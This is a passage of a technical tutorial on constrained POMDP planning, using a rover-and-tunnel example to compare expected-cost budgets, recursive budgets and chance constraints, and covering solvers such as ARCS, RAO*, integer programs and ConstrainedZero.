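A policy can meet its expected-cost budget exactly and still send the rover into tunnel A right after a "rocky" reading. The best policy for the tunnel problem does this under a budget of 5. Entering after that reading has an expected cost of 8, but the budget limits only the average over all missions, and missions with a "clear" reading bring that average down to 5.

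The rarer the bad observation, the higher the expected cost the budget allows after it. If costs are never negative, a history that occurs with probability p can have an expected cost of up to c/p under a budget of c. With a budget of 5, the rover can have an expected cost of 500 after an observation that occurs in one mission in a hundred, as long as the other missions cost nothing. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* raises the same objection, that an unlikely observation may leave the agent with an extremely unsafe belief while the average stays within its limit.

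### The counterexample

Ho and colleagues reduce the cave to two decisions. At the start, the rover can either bypass the tunnels, for a reward of 10 and a guaranteed cost of 5, or drive up to tunnel A, take a free sensor reading and then decide whether to go in. Entering A earns 12 whatever the terrain, while the alternative earns less but has a lower expected cost. The budget is 5 and there is no discounting.

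If the rover drives up and enters A after either reading, its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and its reward is 12. The bypass also costs 5 but earns only 10. Both policies meet the budget and no other policy earns more than 12, so the optimal C-POMDP policy always enters A. In half of all missions, the rover gets a "rocky" reading before it has incurred any cost, and it enters A at an expected cost of 8 even though another available action would fit within 5.

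Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that it follows from the definition of a C-POMDP, so a better solver would not remove it. Banning randomised policies would not remove it either, because the optimal policy in the counterexample is already deterministic. Randomised policies show a different form of the same behaviour, since they typically mix a plan that exceeds the budget with one that stays below it.

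The name makes the example sound worse than it is, because the bypass and the optimal policy do the same damage on average. The bypass does 5 units of damage on every mission, while the optimal policy does 10 on half of the missions and none on the rest. The optimal policy still seems wrong because the rover ignores both the evidence of danger and an alternative within the budget.

### Why replanning changes the decision

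Suppose the rover plans again after the "rocky" reading. It has incurred no cost, so its new budget is 5. Entering A would cost 8, so the new plan takes the alternative. The rover therefore follows a policy that neither plan specified. It earns 12 after a "clear" reading and much less after a "rocky" one, for an average of 6.12 in Ho and colleagues' simulations. If the rover had accounted for replanning from the start, it would have taken the bypass and earned 10.

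*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained* describes this as a mismatch between the robot's planned and actual behavior. The plan allows the robot to exceed the budget after some observations, but the robot will enforce the budget again when it replans.

The mismatch depends on how the agent sets its new budget. If the agent kept the expected costs assigned in the first plan, 8 for the "rocky" case and 2 for the "clear" case, and replanned with those as budgets, it would enter A as before. Threshold UCT passes on its budget this way. The decision changes only when the agent replans with the original budget minus the cost so far, which is natural for anyone who treats 5 as a limit on this mission.

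The same dependence breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the remainder of an optimal policy is itself optimal for the situation the agent has reached. Dynamic programming relies on this principle to work out the best action for each later belief separately and then combine the results. In the counterexample, a solver cannot determine whether the rover may enter A after a "rocky" reading without knowing what the rover does after a "clear" one. If entering A after a "clear" reading cost 4 instead of 2, the average cost would be 6, and the rover could no longer enter A after every "rocky" reading, even though its situation after that reading would be the same.

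Haviv pointed out this failure in 1996 for fully observed constrained MDPs with long-run average costs, and proposed constraining each run instead. Ho and colleagues consider this remedy too conservative when the state is hidden.

### A budget at every history

Their own remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP). It keeps the reward, the costs and the budget c of a C-POMDP, but the budget must hold again at every history the policy can reach. Let W(hₜ) be the expected cost incurred so far:

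W(hₜ) = Σ γᵏ C(bₖ, aₖ), summed over the steps k before t

and let V_C(hₜ) be the expected discounted cost from hₜ onward. The policy must satisfy

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(hₜ) ≤ c

at every reachable hₜ. A C-POMDP requires this only at t = 0, where W is zero.

For planning, it is easier to work with the cost that the agent may still incur. Rearranging the inequality gives V_C(hₜ) ≤ d(hₜ), where

d(hₜ) = (c − W(hₜ)) / γᵗ

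One more action adds γᵗ C(bₜ, aₜ) to W. Substituting this into the definition of d at the next step gives

d(hₜ₊₁) = (c − W(hₜ) − γᵗ C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γᵗ⁺¹ = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

with d(h₀) = c. This is the admissible cost that CPBVI uses as a guide in solving C-POMDPs, but here it is a limit that the policy has to meet. The pair of belief and admissible cost now contains everything the planner needs, and Ho and colleagues prove that Bellman's principle holds for these pairs.

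In the counterexample, driving up to the tunnel costs nothing, so d is 5 after either reading. Entering A after a "rocky" reading is therefore inadmissible, and the best policy takes the bypass. In the tunnel problem from earlier, where A earns 10, B earns 4 and the reading comes first, the two kinds of budget compare as follows:

| Budget | Reward, budget at the start only | Expected cost | Reward, recursive budget | Expected cost |
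|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.75 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Under the recursive budget, the rover may enter A after a "clear" reading if c is at least 2, and after a "rocky" reading if c is at least 8. The number c now limits the expected damage the rover may accept given its reading, so a designer who reuses a value chosen to limit average damage over all readings will get a different policy.

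The recursion has three consequences. First, d does not depend on what the agent observes after acting, because W uses the belief the agent held when it acted. If the rover enters A after a "clear" reading and a damage sensor then reports a bent wheel, the cost counted against its budget is still 2. With a budget of 5, it could accept another 3.

Discounting also makes an unused budget grow. With γ = 0.95 and a budget of 5, a rover that has incurred no cost for 50 steps has an admissible cost of 65, so the constraint is loosest late in a long mission.

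Finally, a recursive budget can give the planner a reason to avoid information. Suppose the sensor reading in the tunnel problem is optional and the budget is 5. If the rover skips the reading, it still believes there is a 50% chance of rocks. Entering A then has an expected cost of exactly 5, so the rover is allowed to enter on every mission and earns 10. If it takes the reading, it has to stay out after a "rocky" result and earns 7. The optimal RC-POMDP policy therefore leaves the sensor off and damages the wheels in half of all missions instead of a tenth. This cannot happen in a C-POMDP, where a free reading never lowers the best achievable reward.

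### Why random choices no longer help

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies the recursive constraints at all times, there is a deterministic optimal one. The proof relies on each history recording the action the agent took. Suppose a policy chooses at random between two actions at some history. The two actions lead to different histories, and the constraint applies to each separately, so a cautious action cannot make up for a costly one.

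It remains to check the constraint at the history where the choice took place. If every next history satisfies V_C ≤ d, then for the chosen action

C(bₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V_C(hₜ₊₁)] ≤ C(bₜ, aₜ) + γ d(hₜ₊₁) = d(hₜ)

where the last step is the recursion. Each action is therefore admissible on its own. The random choice earns the average of their rewards, and the better one earns at least as much, so the planner can always take that one. Repeating the argument at every history removes all the randomness.

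For example, suppose the budget is 5 and the policy enters A with probability 5/8 after a "rocky" reading. The expected cost is 5 before the draw, but if the draw sends the rover in, W is 8 and the policy has broken the constraint. This also addresses the earlier objection to letting a coin flip decide whether a single mission carries a large risk or none.

The result depends on counting the cost already incurred. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit only the expected discounted cost from each history onward, and the limit depends on the current state. An agent in a state with a limit of 0.5 may then take an action with a cost of 1 with probability 0.5, because the cost no longer counts toward the limit once it has been incurred. Their limit does not grow with time, so it is stricter than an RC-POMDP's late in a run, but an agent can incur new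 costs repeatedly as long as the expected future cost stays within the limit at each step.

In Gan and Mandal's setting, the agent sees the state but still needs memory. In their example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability, then moves to a third state, where the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in the first starting state and 1 elsewhere. A policy that looks only at the current state must always refuse the reward, but a policy that remembers the starting state can take it in half of all runs. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, if small violations of the limits are acceptable. It works with the sets of reward and cost pairs achievable from each state. Their result covers finitely many visible states,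 so it does not directly apply to a POMDP, which may have infinitely many reachable beliefs.

### ARCS

ARCS, Ho and colleagues' solver for RC-POMDPs, builds a tree of histories offline. Each node stores a belief, the admissible cost d, and upper and lower bounds on reward and on cost.

1. Before the search, ARCS uses a standard POMDP solver to find a policy with approximately the lowest expected cost. This is the fallback that the agent follows when it leaves the tree.
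2. ARCS extends the tree along a sampled history. Half the time it picks promising actions and the observations that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty about reward, and otherwise it samples at random.
3. Working back to the root, it chooses at each node the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose upper bound on cost is at most d.
4. It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds d, along with every action that could lead to such a node. It also removes actions that cannot beat an admissible alternative.
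5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has an admissible policy whose reward is within a chosen margin ε of the upper bound.

An admissible policy must satisfy the constraint forever, but the tree is finite, so ARCS bounds the fallback policy's cost from each leaf. If the fallback's expected cost never exceeds C_max in any step, its total expected discounted cost is at most C_max / (1 − γ). ARCS certifies a leaf for all time if this bound is at most d at that leaf, or if the fallback's expected cost from there is zero. Otherwise, it certifies the leaf for a limited number of steps. With C_max = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 2, so a leaf with d = 1 is certified for only 13 steps.

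ARCS is sound, meaning that if it stops by itself, its policy is admissible and within ε of the best reward. It is not complete, so it may run forever even when an admissible policy exists. C_max covers every belief, including those the fallback would never reach from the leaf, so ARCS may fail to certify a safe leaf. In some problems it would have to search infinitely deep. A designer can stop it early and take the best policy so far, along with the number of steps for which ARCS has certified it.

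### What the benchmarks count as a violation

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with column generation, both as a fixed policy and with replanning after every step. In the table, the numbers after "Rocksample" are the grid size and the number of rocks. A violation rate is the share of simulated runs in which d falls below zero.

| Problem and budget | Fixed plan: violation rate | Reward | Replanning: violation rate | Reward | ARCS: violation rate | Reward |
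|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, 5 | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.12 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger, 3 | 0.75 | −1.69 | 0.14 | −2.98 | 0.00 | −5.75 |
| Rocksample (4, 4), 1 | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 6.52 |
| Rocksample (5, 7), 1 | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 0.00 | 11.77 |
| Rocksample (7, 8), 1 | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 0.00 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels, 1 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 1.03 |

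A negative d means that the actions taken so far had a total expected cost above the budget, given what the agent believed at the time. It does not mean that anyone observed damage. In the counterexample, the fixed plan's violations are the runs in which the rover enters A after a "rocky" reading. In about a fifth of these, the reading is wrong and the tunnel is clear, but the run still counts as a violation. Conversely, a rover that trusts a "clear" reading and hits rocks has a realised cost of 10, twice the budget, without a violation. Expected and realised cost agree only where the agent knows the cost of each action, as in this version of the tiger problem, where only listening has a cost.

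The Tunnels problem shows the effect of the recursive constraint. A rover chooses among three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and prior probabilities of rocks of 80%, 40% and zero. Column generation sent the rover into the first tunnel in 51% of runs, even when it had observed rocks there, and its average cost was 1.01, almost exactly the budget. ARCS never used that tunnel and chose between the other two according to the rover's readings. Its average cost was 0.44, so some runs still incurred costs. When Ho and colleagues raised the sensor's accuracy from 80% to 95%, column generation's violation rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.49.

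These rates score column generation by a rule it is not designed to satisfy, so they are little evidence of its quality as a C-POMDP solver, but they show that the behaviour in the counterexample is common in standard test problems. Avoiding that behaviour reduced reward by amounts ranging from 2% in one Rocksample problem to nearly 40% in another, though part of this loss may come from ARCS's slower search. With a budget of 1,000, which is too large to constrain the policy, ARCS earned 15.3 on Rocksample (5, 7) after 1,000 seconds and column generation earned 24.0. ARCS treats every history separately, whereas ordinary POMDP solvers share information between beliefs. On a Rocksample problem with 247,809 states, both methods found only the policy that drives straight to the exit.

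Replanning was a poor substitute for the recursive constraint. It reduced violations in five of the six problems but eliminated them only in the counterexample. In the smallest Rocksample problem, it raised the violation rate from 0.51 to 0.78 and lost most of the reward.

### When averaging is the right rule

In defense of the C-POMDP, the average is sometimes what the operator cares about. For example, a company might run thousands of delivery robots and pay one electricity bill. A robot that uses more energy after an unlucky observation does no particular harm, because the others use less and the bill depends only on the total. A recursive budget would make the company give up deliveries for no benefit.

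The first row of the tunnel table shows the same thing about damage. With a budget of 1, the C-POMDP policy enters A only after a "clear" reading, which is what most people would want from a cautious rover. The recursive budget rules this out because entering costs 2. Averaging lets the planner take risks where they yield the most reward, often after a favorable observation. A chance constraint on the whole mission permits the same uneven allocation of risk.

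The reply holds when there are many runs, one party bears all the costs, and the costs are additive. Energy does not always meet these conditions. Ho and colleagues mention a rover with an energy budget, and if that energy comes from the rover's own battery, savings on other missions cannot recharge it. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that has just entered a narrow passage near people, who gain nothing from its low collision risk on emptier routes.

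A designer can limit both the average and the single mission when both matter. In the tunnel example, an average limit of 1 from the start and a cap of 2 after any reading would allow the rover to enter A after a "clear" reading but not after a "rocky" one. An RC-POMDP cannot represent this pair of limits with a single budget, but Gan and Mandal's state-dependent limits can if the sensor reading counts as part of the visible state.

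## Chance constraints and the calculation of execution risk

A designer who wants to limit how often missions go wrong, and not just their average damage, can cap the execution risk. This is the probability, from a given belief onward, that the policy will enter an unsafe state. A run that damages the rover twice must count only once, and the calculation must track the rover's belief as it changes. Santana and colleagues worked out how to do this for POMDPs and based the search algorithm RAO* on the result.

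### The recursion

Let F be the set of unsafe states. The probability that the agent is in one of them now is

r(b) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s in F

Any violation from this point on either exists now or comes later, after a safe present. The execution risk is therefore

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σₒ P(o | safe, b, a) er(b′ₒ)

where a is the policy's action and the sum runs over the observations o that may follow it. At the last step, er(b) is just r(b).

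Every term in the sum is conditional on the agent being safe now. The planner therefore removes the unsafe states from b and divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − r(b) so that they sum to one. It then predicts the next observation from this safe belief and applies Bayes' rule to get b′ₒ. The new belief may put some probability on unsafe states, because the action can fail, and the planner repeats the calculation from b′ₒ.

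The planner has to condition on the rover having stayed safe so far, because the absence of damage is evidence about the terrain. If a rover has driven some way into a tunnel without damage, the tunnel is more likely to be clear.

### A tunnel in two halves

Suppose the rover's belief assigns probability 0.2 to tunnel A being rocky. A sampling site halfway through is worth 6, and another at the far end is worth 4. If the tunnel is rocky, each half has a 50% chance of damaging a wheel. The rover has no damage sensor, and it can keep driving when damaged. At the halfway site, it takes one more terrain reading, which is right 80% of the time, then either drives on or ends the mission there.

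The unsafe states are those in which the rover has just damaged a wheel. After the first half, the possibilities are as follows:

| Situation | Probability | With a "clear" reading | With a "rocky" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, wheel damaged | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Rocks, no damage | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| No rocks | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

After a "clear" reading, r(b) is 0.02 / 0.68, or 0.029. If the rover is undamaged, the probability of rocks is 0.02 / 0.66, or 0.030, so driving on has a risk of 0.015. The execution risk from this belief is 0.029 + 0.971 × 0.015 = 0.044.

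After a "rocky" reading, there is a 25% chance that the rover is already damaged. If it is undamaged, it has a one in three chance of being among rocks, so driving on has a one in six chance of damaging it. The execution risk is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.375.

The initial belief assigns zero probability to damage, so the risk of driving on regardless of the reading is 0.68 × 0.044 + 0.32 × 0.375 = 0.15. Calculating the risk directly gives the same result. The tunnel is rocky with probability 0.2, and a rover in a rocky tunnel avoids damage in both halves with probability 0.25, so the risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.15.

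*Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) expresses the same kind of risk as one minus the expected product of the survival probabilities at each step. In the tunnel, an undamaged rover has an average chance of 0.944 of surviving the second half, so the risk is again 1 − 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.15. The paper excludes discounting from its model because risk matters throughout the plan.

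### Why counting violations gives a different answer

Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on how earlier work on constrained POMDPs handled chance constraints. That earlier work charges a unit cost for each violation, which limits the expected count instead of the risk, as in the ten-patch tunnel. For the tunnel in two halves, the figures are:

| Policy | Expected reward | Execution risk | Expected number of violations |
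|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half only | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drive on after a "clear" reading | 8.72 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Always drive on | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.15 on the expected count would rule out the last policy, although its risk is within a cap of 0.15.

Poupart and colleagues avoid this difference by assuming that the process ends at the first violation, but this assumption also gives the agent information. Khonji and colleagues, who make the same assumption, explain that an agent that is still acting can't have been in a risky state earlier.

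A drone that crashes on its first collision can infer from still flying that it has not collided, but the rover has no damage sensor and cannot tell whether it has been damaged. After a "clear" reading, a planner that assumes the mission ends at the first violation would calculate a 3.0% probability of rocks, while the probability given only the rover's observations is 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%. The lower figure is correct for calculating execution risk, which concerns only the first violation, but not for calculating reward, because damaged rovers also reach the far end.

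*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) notes that CC-POMDPs in general don't require runs to end when they reach a risky state. If runs continue, the planner needs two beliefs for each history: the safe belief for calculating risk and the ordinary belief for calculating reward.

If the agent continues after a violation that it can observe, the chance constraint no longer discourages further violations. Suppose the rover has a perfect damage sensor, which reports a bent wheel. The execution risk from that belief is 1 whatever the rover does next, so the optimal policy can be reckless for the rest of the mission. To limit later violations, a designer has to constrain their expected number or penalize them in the reward.

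### How RAO* searches

RAO* plans forward from the initial belief. Its search graph has a node for each belief it reaches, and each action connects a belief to the beliefs that could follow it, one for each possible observation. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which uses RAO* as the high-level planner for a car, calls this structure a hypergraph.

The graph soon becomes too large to build in full, so RAO* uses two heuristics to estimate what lies beyond the explored part. The reward heuristic must never be too low, or the search might overlook the best plan. The risk heuristic must never be too high, so that the search discards a branch only when the branch is certain to be too risky. In outline, the search works as follows:

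1. RAO* follows the most promising plan so far to a belief that it has not yet expanded.
2. For each action available there, it computes the next beliefs, their probabilities and their current risk r, and estimates the later reward and risk with the heuristics.
3. It calculates a risk bound for each next belief and removes any action that leads to a belief whose estimated risk is above its bound.
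4. Working back to the root, it updates the reward and execution risk of each action and picks the one with the highest reward among those that meet the bound.
5. It repeats these steps until the most promising plan has no unexpanded beliefs left.

The bounds come from rearranging the recursion. If the belief b has a bound Δ_b, the bound for the next belief after observation o is

Δₒ = [ (Δ_b − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σ P(o′ | safe, b, a) h(b′ₒ′) ] / P(o | safe, b, a)

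where h is the risk heuristic and the sum runs over all the other observations o′. The first term is the risk that remains for the future after the planner has accounted for the present. The planner then sets aside the least risk that the other branches could possibly need and assigns the rest to this one.

In the tunnel example, we set the risk cap at 0.12 and use the current risk r as the heuristic. The "clear" branch contributes at least 0.02 to the total risk, so the bound after a "rocky" reading is (0.12 − 0.02) / 0.32, or 0.31. Driving on there has an execution risk of 0.375, which exceeds the bound, so RAO* removes that action. The "rocky" branch contributes at least 0.08, so the bound after a "clear" reading is (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.68, or 0.059. Driving on there has a risk of 0.044, which is within the bound. The resulting policy drives on only after a "clear" reading and earns 8.72.

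Better heuristics let the search remove risky branches sooner. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a competing planner for problems with visible states, acknowledges that RAO* quickly finds optimal deterministic policies for very large problems when it has effective heuristics. It adds that strong heuristics are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment.

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on autonomous science agents and on power supply restoration, the task of reconnecting customers on an electricity network after a fault. Santana's *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, 2016) made RAO* part of a larger planning system, CLARK, which also includes a scheduler for activities of uncertain duration and a programming language in which people can state chance constraints directly.

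### Where the risk goes

Dividing by the probability of the observation makes the bound looser on rarer branches. If the cap for the whole mission is 0.05, a warning light comes on in one mission in 20, and the other branches carry no risk, the bound after the warning can be as high as 0.05 / 0.05, or 1. RAO* would then allow any action after the warning, even one certain to wreck the rover. An expected-cost budget has the same weakness after a bad observation, but the expected cost on a rare branch, unlike risk, is not capped at 1.

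The two-part tunnel shows the effect under a cap of 0.15. The best policy drives on after either reading, even though driving on is 11 times as risky for an undamaged rover after a "rocky" reading as after a "clear" one.

Designers often want risk to differ between branches. Driving on after a "clear" reading adds 2.72 to the expected reward and 0.01 to the execution risk, while driving on after a "rocky" reading adds 1.28 and 0.04. A planner with a limited amount of risk to allocate should therefore allocate it to the "clear" branch first. Requiring the same conditional risk in every branch would reduce the expected reward without making the mission safer overall.

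A designer who objects to high risk on rare branches can also apply the cap after later observations. Khonji and Khalifa's definition lets the bound on execution risk apply at any history. But a cap of 0.12 at every history would prevent the rover from driving even the first half of the tunnel. After a "rocky" reading, there would be a 25% chance that a wheel was already damaged, and ending the mission could not lower that chance. Capping only the risk of new damage, assuming no damage so far, avoids this problem. With a limit of 0.12, the rover could then enter the tunnel, and it would drive on after a "clear" reading but not after a "rocky" one.

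### Is the result really optimal?

Santana and colleagues describe RAO*'s policies as optimal among deterministic policies over a finite horizon. Khonji and Khalifa dispute this and write that the policies may deviate arbitrarily from the optimum. Khonji and colleagues had earlier noted that one can construct a solvable problem for which RAO* reports no solution.

A plan can exceed the cap on total risk even when each branch meets its own bound. Suppose two readings are equally likely, and after either one the rover can earn extra reward through a gamble with a risk of 0.2. Under a cap of 0.1, it can gamble after one reading but not after both. Each branch's bound is calculated as if the other branch took no risk, so both bounds are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the solver keeps the gamble as an option in both. If it then chooses the best plan for each branch separately, both branches gamble and the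 total risk is 0.2. Rejecting the whole plan at that point would be a mistake, because gambling after just one of the readings meets the cap.

A solver avoids the mistake by checking combinations of plans across branches, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Vulcan* states that in the worst case RAO* has to recompute the best policy every time it adds new states, and may enumerate every possible policy.

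RAO* must also finish its search to guarantee that its plan meets the cap. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a cap of 2/3 in which the search stops before exploring one risky state. The simple heuristic suggested by Santana and colleagues estimates the later risk from that state as zero, so an action that leads towards it seems acceptable, but any deterministic policy that takes the action has a risk of 3/4. An optimistic estimate is right for pruning during the search, but certifying an unfinished plan requires an estimate that is never too low.

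### Iterative RAO* for vehicles

In driving, the planner must also account for other road users, whose intentions it cannot observe. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Jasour and colleagues, 2018) models traffic as a CC-POMDP with one controlled vehicle and several uncontrolled ones. Each vehicle chooses from a set of manoeuvres, and the risk is the probability that the controlled vehicle violates its safety constraints.

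Before the drive, the system builds a library of probabilistic manoeuvres for its own vehicle and plans an initial policy. On the road, it can quickly look up sequences of manoeuvres as the traffic changes. The search algorithm, iterative RAO*, repeatedly generates plans that satisfy the risk bound over a finite horizon. Huang and colleagues demonstrated it on two driving problems.

Such a bound covers only one planning window. Khonji and colleagues consider ten seconds a reasonable horizon for a self-driving car. If a planner allows a 1% risk in every ten-second window and always uses all of it, the probability of at least one violation in an hour is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%. To keep the risk for the hour below 1%, the designer could allow only about 0.003% per window. Any planner that renews its risk allowance when it replans has this problem, however accurately it calculates the risk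 within each window.

Driving models may also not need hidden states. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, study planning with visible states and a chance constraint. They point out that models whose observations are predictions of other vehicles' manoeuvres can be rewritten in this form, with the predictions as part of the transitions. The size of their formulation grows only polynomially with the horizon.

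When states are hidden, planners generally have to list histories, because two histories that end in the same physical state can leave the agent with different beliefs. With 3 actions, 2 observations and 10 steps, about 36 million histories end in an action. If the agent can see which of 100 states it is in, the planner needs only 3,000 combinations of state, action and time step for the same 10 steps.

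### Integer programs

RAO* searches for a plan and calculates its risk along the way. Khonji and colleagues instead calculate the risk of every possible action in advance and let a standard solver choose among them. Let q be a history that ends in an action, and let x_q be 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises

Σ u_q x_q

subject to

Σ r_q x_q ≤ Δ − r(b₀)

and to constraints that make the chosen actions form a valid plan. Here u_q is the probability of the observations in q multiplied by the expected reward of the last action. The constant r_q is the probability that the agent gets through the earlier steps of q safely and that the last action then causes the first violation. Neither constant depends on the policy, so the program is linear even though the recursion multiplies probabilities together.

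For the tunnel, let x₁ stand for driving the first half, x₂ for driving on after a "clear" reading and x₃ for driving on after a "rocky" one. The program becomes

maximise 6x₁ + 2.72x₂ + 1.28x₃

subject to 0.1x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.04x₃ ≤ Δ

where x₂ and x₃ can be 1 only if x₁ is. With Δ = 0.12, the solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, as with RAO*. The solver considers the branches together, so it handles the two-gamble problem correctly without any special rule for dividing the risk.

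The 2019 version of the program allows at most one action after each observation, so a plan may stop early. Khonji and colleagues justify this by interpreting the lack of an action as a safe manoeuvre. Where no such manoeuvre exists, stopping may be dangerous. Khonji and Khalifa's version requires exactly one action at every point until the planning period ends.

They also extend the program to actions of different lengths, which ordinary CC-POMDPs don't represent directly. In their example, a robot crosses a three-by-three grid to a corner worth 100 or to the cell below it, worth 10. The short route takes 4 seconds but includes two moves that each have a 10% chance of ending in a fire, so its execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The other route goes through mud and takes 6 seconds. With a risk cap of 0.2 and a time limit of 5.5 seconds, the short route earns 81 on average and the muddy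 one 9. A cap of 0.1 rules out the short route. The robot can see its position, and its two slips are independent, so avoiding the first doesn't change the probability of the second.

Khonji and Khalifa avoid building the whole tree of histories by solving a series of programs for parts of it and using the solutions to guide the search. They report that their approach outperforms the leading existing solver for fixed-horizon CC-POMDPs.

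When states are visible, the planner can merge histories that reach the same state at the same time. Alyassi and Khonji then need to track two sets of probabilities. The probability of reaching each state determines the reward, and the probability of reaching it without an earlier violation determines the risk. A binary variable for each action forces both sets to follow the same policy.

### Hardness and approximation

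POMDPs are hard to solve even without a constraint. Khonji and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Lusena and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward when the planning horizon grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the horizon is fixed, an unconstrained POMDP is easy in theory, because the number of histories is then polynomial in the numbers of actions and observations.

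Adding a constraint makes even the fixed-horizon problem hard. Khonji and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard with only two steps and fully visible states. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the agent's first action takes it at random to one of many states, each offering one risky but rewarding action. Choosing where to take the risk is then the same as choosing which items to pack, with expected rewards as values, contributions to the execution risk as weights, and Δ as the weight limit.

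An exact solution may therefore take very long, but the same connection leads to a good approximation. Khonji and colleagues adapt a method for knapsack problems whose items have to be packed in a certain order:

1. The algorithm divides the largest single reward P by n/ε, where n is the number of histories that end in an action and ε is the error the designer accepts. It rounds every reward down to a multiple of the result.
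2. It works through the tree of histories and records, for each part of the tree and each level of rounded reward, the smallest risk with which a plan can reach that level.
3. It selects the highest reward level whose smallest risk is within the cap, and reads off the plan that reaches it.

The algorithm rounds only rewards, so the plan meets the risk cap exactly, and its reward is at least 1 − ε times that of the best deterministic plan. For a safety constraint, it is better to approximate the reward than the risk. CALP approximates both the reward and the cost.

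The running time is proportional to n³/ε, which is polynomial only because the horizon is fixed. With 3 actions, 2 observations and 3 steps, n is 129, and an error of 10% requires about 21 million operations, which a laptop can do easily. With 10 steps, the figure is about 5 × 10²³, which would take a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations per second more than five days. Each further step multiplies the number of operations by about 216. Khonji and colleagues therefore show that the difficulty comes more from the length of the plan than from the accuracy required, but they don't provide a practical solver for long missions.

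### What randomisation would add

Much of this difficulty comes from requiring deterministic policies. Letting the variables in the tunnel program take any value between 0 and 1 makes it an ordinary linear program. With Δ = 0.12, the solution sets x₃ to 0.25, so the rover drives on after one in four "rocky" readings. Its expected reward rises from 8.72 to 9.04, and its execution risk is exactly 0.12.

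Khonji and Khalifa are reluctant to use randomised policies under a chance constraint and leave them for future work. They argue that a randomised policy satisfies a constraint only in expectation, whereas a chance constraint should hold for the actual probability of failure.

Whether the objection holds depends on when the designer measures the risk. If the probability covers the policy's random draws as well as the terrain and the sensor, the tunnel mixture has a true failure probability of 0.12 and meets the cap. If the cap must hold after the draw, the mixture violates it, because a rover that has drawn "always drive on" has a risk of 0.15.

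A designer who wants a deterministic policy can still use a linear program. Alyassi and Khonji first solve their program for visible states with fractional variables. They then draw one action for each state and time step, with probabilities proportional to those fractions, and check whether the resulting policy meets every risk cap. If it doesn't, they draw again. The draws happen only during planning, so the agent follows the same fixed policy that was checked. In their experiments, this method found policies with close to the optimal reward in a reasonable time.

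## Chance constraints in large problems and on accumulated cost

To calculate execution risk exactly, a planner has to work through every observation that could follow an action. A robot with a laser sensor, or an aircraft tracking an intruder, can receive a continuous range of observations, so no planner can list them all. Planners for such problems estimate the risk from samples or with a neural network, or change what the constraint measures to make it easier to check.

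### Learning to predict failure

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to estimate the value of a position and suggest moves, which makes its tree search much narrower and shallower. BetaZero applies the same idea to POMDPs, with beliefs in place of board positions. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds a third output to the network, the probability that the agent will fail from the current belief onward. This output replaces the hand-designed heuristics of RAO* and the long simulated runs that other planners use, which require a lot of computation when every step needs a belief update.

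Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent runs many simulated episodes in parallel and chooses each action by tree search with the current network. At every step, the program records the belief, the search's preferences among the actions, the reward that followed and whether the agent failed at that step or later.
2. The program trains the network on these records. The labels for failure are 0 or 1, so the third output learns the share of runs that failed from similar beliefs.

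The network receives only summary statistics of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation. In the LightDark problem, where the robot has to stop within 1 unit of the origin, those two numbers are the only input. Very different beliefs can share them, and the network then has to give those beliefs the same failure probability. For example, a bell-shaped belief with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 gives the robot about a 50% chance of being close enough to stop. A belief split evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 has the same mean and standard deviation, but stopping is certain to fail.

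During the search, the failure estimate F(b, a) for an action is the average over simulations of

p + (1 − p) p′

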